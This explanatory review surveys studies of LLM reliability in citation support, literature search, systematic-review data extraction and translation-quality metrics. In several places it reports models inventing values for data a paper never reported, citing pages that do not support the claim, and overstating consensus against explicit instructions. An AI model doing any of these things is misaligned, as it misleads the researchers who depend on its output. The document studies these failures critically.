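Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with an overview's score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may write much of the answer from what it learned in training and then look for pages to link to, which could explain this, but the study couldn't test it. For some questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

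Someone who reads the first few search results gets sources at least as good as those the overview cites. Agnoli and colleagues found the cited websites slightly less authoritative than the top five results. Xu and colleagues rated the cited websites as more credible than the first page of results, but this advantage disappeared when they compared the citations with only the top five, and it reversed for the top three.

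### Do the citations in deep-research reports hold up?

Deep-research tools plan and carry out many searches, then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on this task, checking whether each cited link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

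| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 84 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99 | 87 | 39 |

A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

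More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. The drop could also occur because a model with little material makes simpler claims, which are easier to support.

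The support rates are probably too low. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the test also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been for those sentences. An LLM judged whether each page supported the claim. For the topic check, it received only 5,000 characters of the page, or about 800 words. If the same limit applied to the support check, it would have rejected claims that rest on a later part of a long paper.

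*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests that give different rates. In DeepResearch Bench, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. In DRACO, which uses tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions and scoring rules, so these figures don't show that one tool is better than another.

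Entirely invented references seem to be less of a problem than they were. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Tang, Duan and Cai in which at most 52% of LLM-generated references matched a real article. When they tested literature-review tools themselves in July and August 2026, every article named in the five scored searches existed, although two search reports gave real articles the wrong titles. They excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the dataset that contained the answers. That search did include a non-existent article.

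Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools 102 articles as PDFs and asked for a supporting quotation from each. All 100 quotations from Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and all 101 from Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) matched the articles word for word. NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 out of 101. When NotebookLM wrote a synthesis of the same articles, it used two direct quotations and got the source details of both wrong. It gave the wrong page number for one, and the other came from a referee's comment on the cited article, not the article itself.

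### How much of the literature do the tools find?

The 102 articles all mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Researchers had collected them for a published review by searching four databases and journal collections for the exact phrase. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to do the same.

| Tool | Found without a controlled login | Found with a university library login |
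|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | 7 | – |

Together, the five tools found 57 articles without the library login. Gemini reported another 19 but didn't name them, so nobody could check them. Access made a large difference, and paywalls were only part of the problem. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before it had the login, even though they are free to read a year after publication. Some older articles were available only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

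These barriers affect older articles more than recent ones. The tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A review based on such a search could make a field look newer than it is.

Finding every use of a phrase is harder than most literature searches, and 84 of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing. But each tool also missed between 6 and 14 of the 18 articles that discuss it in depth.

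When given all the PDFs, the tools recognised the 18 in-depth articles but also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, which would make the topic look better studied than it is. Their syntheses were mostly accurate, but two expert reviewers found little insight in them. All three tools overstated how much the literature agrees. NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus", despite a prompt instructing it not to call anything a consensus unless the sources showed one.

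One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as do several of the articles. In the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the citations would not have caught this mistake, and it took an expert to notice it.

Other tests also found low coverage. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best deep-research tool, running OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys. In a repeat with three newer tools, none found more than 25%. In *InsightRAG*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that no existing system found more than 11% of the references in surveys written by humans on ten computer-science topics. They were presenting their own system, so they had some reason to choose a test on which others do badly.

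A search can miss many of the references in a human-written list without missing most of what matters. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had an LLM rate the relevance of the references in 250 computer-science papers. It rated only 51% of them as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers in equally long lists from the best AI rankers. The papers' authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as those rankers to choose work by the authors themselves or a co-author. But the LLM was given only the title and abstract of each reference, so it would have undervalued papers cited for a method or software.

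Sahu and colleagues also built a search system that found over 80% of the references that humans had cited, but it had to return about 10,000 papers to do so, far more than anyone would read. Its best top-100 lists contained only 22% of the references. The system started from the full text of a finished paper, which someone beginning a literature review doesn't have.

### Missing human baselines and old models

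A common objection to audits of AI tools is that they don't show how well people would do. It applies to the EBU study, both studies of AI Overviews, and the test by Onweller and colleagues, because none of them had people answer the same questions and judged their answers by the same rules. The EBU study therefore can't show whether a journalist answering 30 questions in a hurry would have given answers with fewer significant issues than the assistants did.

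Baethge and Jergas found that about 17% of citations in medical papers misrepresent their source, which is the closest human figure for comparison. An AI rate of one unsupported claim in nine, or about 11%, looks better than that, while the rates from Agnoli and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues look worse. The comparison is rough because some of the automatic checkers reject claims that a human reader would accept.

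The objection applies only partly to Al Kalbani and colleagues. They used a human review as their standard, but they treated its database as correct and didn't ask the experts to score a human synthesis alongside the three from AI tools. The objection doesn't apply to Lozano and colleagues' comparison with headache specialists, which included human answers.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the EBU's 45% and 31% in July 2026, over a year after the broadcasters collected the answers. The BBC's own figure had fallen by 14 points in about six months, so the 45% shouldn't be used as an estimate for current assistants. Newer models have also replaced those that Onweller and colleagues tested, and o3 is older still. The tests by Al Kalbani and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues,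 from July to September 2026, are better guides to current tools. The findings about access may stay relevant for longer, because a better model still can't read an article that a website blocks.

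## Can LLMs extract study data for systematic reviews?

LLMs make few mistakes when copying plainly stated facts from papers, such as the country where a study took place. They make more with results and with questions that call for interpretation, so people still need to check the extracted data.

A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet set criteria and combines their findings, often in a statistical analysis. In data extraction, reviewers copy defined facts from each study into a table. For the invented trial of light therapy, the table might list 60 people per group, 24 minutes of extra sleep in the light therapy group and 9 minutes in the waiting-list group. Swapping the last two numbers would make a 15-minute gain look like a 15-minute loss.

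Data extraction is a good test of LLM reliability because most cells in an extraction table have one correct answer that anyone can look up, whereas two very different summaries can both be accurate. LLM extraction can also be compared with an established human process. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), Cochrane considers this highly desirable for all other data too.

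### Accuracy by type of item

Early models also extracted easy items more accurately than hard ones. *Evaluating the OpenAI’s GPT-3.5 Turbo’s performance in extracting information from scientific articles* found that GPT-3.5 named the right country for all 17 papers it could read, but got the odds ratios and their confidence intervals right for only 7.

In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 about ten papers that modelled the spread of COVID-19. Half of the 60 items were facts that a paper either stated or didn't, such as the location and the type of model. The other half were ratings, on a six-step scale starting at "no mention", of how the paper's model handled people's behaviour, such as whether they followed public health rules.

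*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in May and June 2024 on 36 papers about treating sepsis. It separated background items, such as study design and participants, from outcomes, such as the number of deaths. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) used newer models on eight papers about young people who needed a second operation on a knee ligament.

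| Test | Model | Easier items correct | Harder items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 93% (study settings) | 50% (treatment of behaviour) |
| Oami and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 81% (outcomes) |
| Oami and colleagues | GPT-4o | 82% | 64% (outcomes) |
| Oami and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 28% (outcomes) |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both correct | 100% (study details) | 86% (outcomes), 69% (second operation) |

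GPT-4's scores on the COVID-19 papers probably overstate its accuracy. Mahmoudi and colleagues rewrote most of their prompts several times while testing them on the same ten papers, and GPT-4 got only 26 of the 60 items right with the first versions. It still got 15 interpretive items wrong after the rewrites, and in 8 of these it reported something about behaviour that the researchers had not found anywhere in the paper.

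The gap in the sepsis test is partly due to the marking. A background cell counted as free of errors if about 80% of the information was right, while an outcome cell needed the exact numbers. Most of the errors in outcome data were missing values, and only 4% to 10% were fabricated, depending on the model. Gemini's very low score came almost entirely from missing values, and it rose to 63% when researchers prompted it to look for problems in its answer and improve it. Missing values are less dangerous than fabricated ones as long as they leave a visible blank, because a reviewer can fill it in from the paper, but a cell wrongly marked "not reported" is easier to overlook.

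The models also gave different answers on different days. Oami and colleagues repeated the whole extraction twice, and on average only 45% to 66% of the outcome cells stayed the same, depending on the model.

A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which papers and data items were tested. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes a system that scored 73% with GPT-4o on one set of papers and 96% on another. With the newer o3 it scored 75% on a third set, and its developers considered it inadequate for extracting numbers.

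The file format can matter as much as the model. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 was 69% accurate when software extracted the text from PDFs, and 100% accurate when people selected the text by hand. It also cites a drop in sensitivity, the share of reported data that the model extracts correctly, from 75% for papers in English to 36% for papers in other languages.

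Models have particular trouble when a paper doesn't report a value. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found errors in 5.2% of the data that GPT-4o extracted. According to Gong and colleagues, these were values the model made up instead of reporting as missing. They add that GPT-4o gave the same answer when asked again 94% of the time in general, but only 77% when the information wasn't in the paper.

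### Accepting what two models agree on

To reduce the checking, reviewers can have two different models extract the same data separately, as two human reviewers would, then accept the answers that match and look up the rest themselves. Gong and colleagues report that this raised accuracy to 94% and cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

Those figures come from a 2024 test of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on reports of prostate cancer trials. On the 17 reports kept back for the final test, the models agreed on 342 of 391 answers, and 94% of the agreed answers were correct. "Raised" is a little misleading, though, because comparing the models didn't change any answers. Across all 391 answers, the two models were right 89% and 90% of the time. The comparison separated out the 49 disagreements, which included many of the wrong answers. On those, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and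 Claude 50%.

A person who looked up and corrected all of those 49 answers would have checked 13% of the data and raised overall accuracy to about 95%. This method would miss the other 5%, about 20 answers, because both models gave the same wrong answer.

If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of answers (0.11 × 0.10), or about 4 out of 391. Shared errors were therefore at least five times as common as they would be by chance. This isn't surprising, since both models read the same unclear sentences and badly laid-out tables and learned from similar text.

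Nearly all the shared errors seem to have been omissions, because the values that both models reported were almost always right. When two models make up a number, they usually produce different ones, so comparing their outputs reveals the error. If both miss the same table, their outputs agree that the value wasn't reported. This would explain why requiring agreement removed so many hallucinations but fewer of the other errors.

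In the test, each model was also shown the other's answer to see whether the two could settle their disagreements without a person. They then agreed on 25 of the 49, but only 76% of those answers were correct. Accepting those answers would save a reviewer 25 checks but let through about six more errors.

Shared errors were a larger part of the problem with newer models. Vivekanantha and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully correct in 315 of 384 fields. In the other 69, at least one model gave an incomplete or wrong answer. Both were incomplete in 28 of these, with the same answer in 27, and both were wrong in another 15. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have missed at least 27 of the 69 faulty fields, and possibly 42 if the wrong answers also matched. Many of the omissions were minor, such as a correct average without the range, but the comparison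 would not have alerted a reviewer who needed the range.

According to the paper's abstract, at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its table add up to 339 of 384, or 88%. The test was small, and the surgeon in training who graded the answers knew they came from the models. Both models together took about an hour and cost $3.22.

### Errors that experts and models missed

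*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* shows more clearly what people and models each overlook. It covered 24 papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. For each paper, three of seven experts answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge, and a trainee with a statistics background answered the more factual ones, including whether the paper contradicted itself.

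The trainee found 13 contradictions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano found none. But GPT-5 found five contradictions that the trainee had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three. GPT-5 raised two false alarms, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised one and GPT-5 Nano raised four. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false alarm was that the numbers in a subgroup didn't add up, although its own answer showed that they did.

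The pattern was similar for mistakes in statistics or in how results were presented. The trainee found four, including a wrongly drawn Venn diagram. The models found only one of those, a miscalculated percentage, but GPT-5 found three others that the trainee had missed. In one paper, it also found three irrelevant references that were missed in the human check.

The models did far better when they received only the passages, tables and figures that contained the trainee's 13 contradictions. GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise contradictions but miss them in a full paper. However, selecting the right passages is already much of the search, and a reviewer with a new paper doesn't know which ones to select. Giving a model one section or table at a time may still be worthwhile.

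The models' answers were more alike than the experts'. On questions about method, the models raised and omitted the same points, while the experts tended to raise different ones. A second model may therefore add less new information than a second expert. The models did differ in how strict they were. One paper compared mouse populations with breast cancer rates, which is only indirect evidence, but the two Gemini models judged that it met 8 and 10 of the 10 criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

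### The dispute over a perfect score

A Japanese trial reported that extraction with an LLM was 100% accurate. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) had five reviewers fill in a form about papers on mpox, a viral disease. For 9 of the 20 tasks, the reviewers had a summary by OpenAI's o3, and for the other 11 they worked from the paper. They were 7.9 minutes faster with the summary, but the 95% interval runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. The trial's first author, who didn't know which reviewers had used the LLM, judged every answer in both groups to be accurate.

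Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, argue that the trial barely tested data extraction. Their main objections are about what the model read and what it had to find:

- The tool passed only the first 10,000 characters of each paper to o3, as Ishikane and colleagues also state in their methods. That was 19% to 30% of the text. Two of the four papers in the published data were reviews with no results section, and the cut-off removed part or all of the results from the other two.
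- The model filled in fields such as theme, time, place and person, plus a short summary. A reader could get all of these from the abstract, and none of them asked for a result such as the size of an effect.
- The marking let errors through. One reviewer wrote that a vaccine study began enrolling in April 2022, when its title gives August. The same reviewer reported 309 vaccinated patients, but 309 was the number of people with mpox. The summary still counted as accurate.

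These objections are convincing. A score of 100% in both groups means little if the marker accepted a wrong date and a wrong patient group. Challener and O'Horo don't state whether that reviewer had used the LLM, so we can't tell whether the tool caused the two errors. Even so, the errors mean that the trial can't support the claim of "perfect data accuracy".

They also question the time saving. Reviewers with the LLM read a summary in Japanese, their native language, while the others had the English paper, so some of the saving may have come from translation. One reviewer also worked on the same article twice, taking 58 minutes without the LLM and 36 minutes with it 11 days later. Challener and O'Horo point out that this 22-minute difference is nearly three times the reported effect. But these were only two of the 20 tasks, and leaving them out would reduce the unadjusted difference between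 the group averages from 7.0 minutes to about 5.7. They may have had more influence on the trial's statistical model, which adjusted for reviewer and paper.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol from June 2026, describes a stronger test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but has no results yet. One team will extract data from 100 trials in children by hand, and another will use Claude. A second person on each team will check the data. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, and test whether Claude can correct its own errors. A senior researcher who doesn't know which team produced which answer will check every disagreement against the trial's paper. The plan doesn't include checking answers on which the teams agree, so it will miss any errors that both teams make.

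### How often people make mistakes

The best comparison with human extraction comes from a trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, which Cochrane cites in its training material. Two people extracting data together got 11.0% of items wrong, compared with 9.0% when Claude extracted the data and a person worked with it. Major error rates were similar, at 2.7% for the human teams and 2.5% with Claude, and using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Because a person worked with Claude, these results don't show that it could work alone.

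The COVID-19 papers allow a rough comparison between GPT-4 and a single researcher. Before discussing their answers, the two researchers in Mahmoudi and colleagues' study disagreed on 6 of the 30 plain facts and 11 of the 30 interpretive items. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so at least 10% of their individual answers on plain facts and 18% on interpretive items were wrong. GPT-4's final error rates were 7% and 50%. GPT-4 was therefore at least as good as one researcher at finding plain facts in these papers, and much worse at interpreting them. GPT-4's answers also revealed four mistakes in the researchers' coding, all about plain facts.

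This supports using a model as a second extractor for simple items. The model and the person would make different mistakes at least some of the time, so reviewers could look for errors where the two disagree. Results and interpretive items still need two people if the review depends on them.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane and three other organisations that support systematic reviews (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) allow their authors to use AI under certain conditions. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out these conditions. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, must be able to show that AI doesn't compromise its methods, and must keep the use of AI under human oversight. They must also report any use of AI to make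 or suggest judgements, including data extraction, but generally not its use to correct spelling.

The report should give the tool's name, version and date of use, what it did, why the authors consider it sound enough for the review, and its limitations. Authors should also disclose any interest they have in the tool and, where practical, publish their prompts and the output. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a review from September 2026, discloses its use of Claude Opus 4.8, lists tasks such as checking the extracted data against the papers, and states that the human author verified every decision. It doesn't cite any evidence of how well the model performs those tasks.

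The statement builds on the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. The third RAISE paper covers how to choose and use a tool, and Cochrane advises its authors to follow it. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, explains that all LLM-based tools are currently rated "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers can either have people verify the output or validate the tool within their own review by comparing it with the usual method. Good results on someone else's papers are not enough by themselves.

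There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool has to be. Cochrane has set limits for its CESAR trial, which will compare AI tools with human reviewers in about 15 review updates. It will stop using a tool for data extraction if sensitivity is below 92% or major errors exceed 3%. It is aiming for at least 97% sensitivity and at most 2% major errors, and will also drop a tool that has no realistic chance of reaching those targets. The o3 system that scored 75% for accuracy also had a sensitivity of 75%, well below the 92% minimum. If both projects define a major error in the same way, the human teams in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, with 2.7% major errors, would be within the 3% limit but miss the 2% target.

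*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for CESAR, published in August 2026. Knowledgespeak reports that Cochrane hoped to complete the study in the second half of the year and then write up the results.

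## How is translation quality measured, and do the measures still work?

Translation quality is harder to measure than the accuracy of extracted data because a sentence can have many good translations. The standard measures still distinguish good translation systems from poor ones fairly well. They are much worse at detecting whether a particular translation by a strong model contains a mistake that would mislead a researcher.

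Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where many systems translate the same texts and people judge the translations segment by segment. A segment may be a single sentence or a short passage.

### Comparing a translation with a reference

The oldest automatic metrics measure how much of a machine translation matches a human reference translation. BLEU, from 2002, counts matching words and short sequences of words, and penalizes translations that are too short. chrF, from 2015, counts matching sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets some credit.

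Suppose the reference is "Light therapy may lengthen sleep in older adults".

| Machine translation | Matching words | Matching word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Light therapy may shorten sleep in older adults" | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| "Treatment with light might help older people sleep longer" | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

The first translation reverses the finding and gets by far the higher score. The second is correct but uses different words.

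Learned metrics are designed to compare meaning instead. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to predict the score a person would give. Its developers trained it on human scores from earlier WMT competitions. Google's MetricX is also trained on human ratings, and a version of COMET called xCOMET gives a score and marks the words that are probably wrong. These metrics can give a good paraphrase a high score. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) warns that they work less well on languages and subjects missing from their training data, and that it is hard to tell why a translation got the score it did.

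### Scoring without a reference

A researcher who needs a letter translated has no reference translation to compare the result with. Quality estimation metrics, such as COMET's relative CometKiwi, score a translation using only the source and the translation itself. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) reports that these metrics now perform about as well as those that use a reference.

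Developers can also use quality estimation inside a translation system, which writes several versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest score. A similar metric will then overrate the system, because the chosen versions include some that such metrics score too high. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives this warning about its own automatic ranking and says that human judgements will replace it.

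An LLM judge can score a translation with or without a reference translation, and list its errors. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that LLM judges were the best automatic method for ranking whole systems. For scoring single segments, though, three older reference-based metrics, including chrF, did best. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation.

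A judge can be good at ranking translation systems but bad at scoring individual segments, because random mistakes average out over thousands of segments. Someone translating a single letter doesn't get the benefit of this averaging, so a judge's success at ranking systems is little reason to trust its score for one translation.

Models don't seem to need to be large to rank well. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat traditional learned metrics at ranking. Researchers could run such models on their own hardware, which matters if the text is confidential.

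Finding the exact error is harder. Almaghout and colleagues cite results from WMT25 in which the best automatic systems scored 9% to 13% at marking the characters that contain errors, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Human annotators scored 47% when their markings were compared with each other's.

As with summaries, some apparent false alarms are real errors that people missed. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment in translations from Chinese, about twice as many as the human annotators. For example, it marked an error that the annotators had not in "The battery is working", where the Chinese says the battery is in use. Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o was right, and that in many cases the models were more sensitive to subtle errors than people.

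*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports the most favourable result for LLM judges. Gemini 3 Flash's scores correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or higher in all five languages tested, whereas two human annotators' scores typically correlate at 0.48. But the 0.48 figure comes from other translations, and correlations are higher when a test mixes very good and very bad translations, so the judge's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

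### How people mark errors

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each error, label its type, such as omission or grammar, and grade it as minor or major. The usual formula gives 1 penalty point for a minor error and 5 for a major one:

penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors

(Minor punctuation errors cost only 0.1.) Suppose two systems translate the light-therapy abstract.

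| Translation | Minor errors | Major errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact is right, but five phrases are awkward | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reads perfectly, but "lengthen" has become "shorten" | 0 | 1 | 5 |

With a sixth awkward phrase, the accurate translation would rank last. A researcher could safely cite the trial from that translation, but the smooth one would give them a false result, with no sign of the error in the English.

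Averages have the same problem. An average penalty of 1 per segment could come from one awkward phrase in every segment or a reversed finding in every fifth. Anyone choosing a system for research should therefore check the number of major accuracy errors, if the evaluation reports it, as well as the overall score.

ESA (Error Span Annotation) is quicker. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without labelling the type, then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. In the guidance Lavie and colleagues describe, 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Rankings use this overall score instead of adding up the errors, so an annotator can give the reversed finding 20 and the awkward version 80.

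However, ESA data don't separate errors of meaning from errors of style. WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025. In the 2026 evaluation, annotators marked 561,481 errors and graded 49% of them as major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). They didn't record the type of each error, so a major error could be a reversed finding or a sentence that is very hard to read.

### When the reference is not the best translation

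Metrics that compare a translation with a human reference depend on the quality of that reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports how human references ranked at WMT, where annotators score them by MQM alongside machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference ranked first in any of the three pairs. The reference came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth.

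Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. These figures overstate how bad the references were, because a segment counts even if its only error is minor. For English to Chinese in 2022, annotators marked errors in 86% of the reference segments, yet the reference still ranked first. That set also had three rounds of annotation, which gave annotators more chances to mark an error.

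Kim and colleagues then tested how metrics respond to a faulty reference. They scored each machine translation twice, once against the original reference and once against a damaged copy. A metric failed on a segment if the translation scored higher against the damaged copy. They did this for translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, with seven kinds of damage.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 replace names in the reference, for example changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. The failure rate was 98% for chrF, 27% for xCOMET and 23% for MetricX-24. The researchers conclude that no metric detects a swapped name. The swaps also changed which system ranked higher in up to 8 of 36 pairs with chrF, and in up to 3 with MetricX-24.

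The chrF result is odd, though. Changing a name in the reference removes characters that matched the translation, so the score should fall slightly. Instead it rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, and it rose most in the segments with the fewest changed names. The name changes alone can't explain this, so the altered references may have differed from the originals in other ways that brought them closer to the machine translations. If so, the failure rates for xCOMET and MetricX-24 may be too high as well.

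When an added or missing "not" reversed the meaning, all five metrics that used a reference failed on 7% of segments or fewer. But the change in score was small. chrF fell by 5 points for a reversed meaning and by 20 for typos, and MetricX-24's score changed seven times as much for typos. Some difference is reasonable because the typos affected 30% to 90% of the reference. Still, a single reversed finding could easily have no noticeable effect on the average score for a long text.

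Kim and colleagues also looked at references with natural errors. They compared the scores of 288 correct translations, some with a flawed reference and some with a clean one. xCOMET gave lower scores where the reference was flawed, but so did CometKiwi, which doesn't use the reference. The flawed references probably belonged to harder sentences, so this test can't show how much the flaws themselves lowered xCOMET's scores.

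WMT has changed its references. According to its instructions (WMT, 2026), the 2026 references are either machine translations that people have corrected or "pseudo-references" that a program has selected. The change may remove some human mistakes, but it could also favour systems whose wording resembles the machine translation that the editor started from.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini judge translations without a reference translation. Two language pairs included both a corrected machine translation and one that a person had written from scratch. In both pairs, the corrected version ranked 1st and the one written from scratch ranked 15th. The ranking alone can't show whether the corrected versions were more polished or the judge prefers translations that stay close to the structure of the source.

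### A test made of failures

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, September 2026) uses pass-or-fail rules instead of general quality scores. It contains 3,456 hard-to-translate inputs in 109 languages. For each input, a contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more verification rules that describe the likely mistake. An LLM then checks a translation against the rules, and the translation passes only if it follows all of them.

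One of the inputs is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." In Czech, the usual word for a nurse is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although nurses who hold a men's record are men. The rule for this sentence is that the checker should reject that word. In another example, an English notice about conference papers, most models translated "paper" into German as "Papier", the material, instead of "Artikel" or "Paper".

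Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the texts. The table gives results for six models and the human translations. Gemma 4, an open model, checked the rules and gave a general quality score. The last column gives scores from a quality-estimation version of COMET.

| Translator | Passed all rules (%) | LLM judge's score | COMET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1 | 78.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 83.3 | 64.6 |
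| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4 | 87.2 | 65.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.9 | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7 | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3 | 77.4 | 66.7 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.9 | 69.8 |

COMET ranks these seven in exactly the reverse of their order by rules passed. The LLM judge did a little better, since it put Google Translate last, but it rated four of the models above the human translations. If a model doesn't work out that the nurses are men, a judge may miss it too, while a checker that has been told what to look for has a much easier job.

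These scales are also hard to interpret. The judge's score of 87 for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mean that 87% of the translations were right, and Zouhar and colleagues note that COMET's quality-estimation scores mostly lie between 60 and 80, whatever the translation.

The pass rates can't be used as everyday error rates, because Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed. A model that mistranslates 1 sentence in 100 and one that mistranslates 1 in 10,000 would both score 0% on a test made up only of sentences that both got wrong. The 911 texts in the table were also among the hardest in the collection. Even people looking for failures needed about ten attempts, on average, to find a valid example.

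The comparison with human translators is also uneven, because the human translation had to pass the rules to enter the benchmark, and the person who wrote it usually wrote the rules too. To check for bias, Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual annotators to score translations of 317 examples. The annotators gave the human translations 81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77 before seeing the rules, then 91 and 68 after seeing them. As with the rechecked labels for summaries, the rules may have revealed real mistakes or made small ones seem worse.

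Zouhar and colleagues prevented most of the mistakes by putting the rules into the translation prompt, which raised the average pass rate from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate rose only to 13%. A researcher who knows that a term is ambiguous should therefore explain it in the prompt, though this doesn't help with ambiguities that nobody has noticed.

### How far do expert annotators agree?

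All the automatic measures are tested against human judgements, but these depend heavily on who the judges are and how long they take. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had people re-examine English-to-Russian translations of 497 segments from WMT24. Each segment had eight translations, seven by machines and one by a person.

| Annotators | Method | Median time per translation | Errors per segment |
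|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| 13 professional linguists | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

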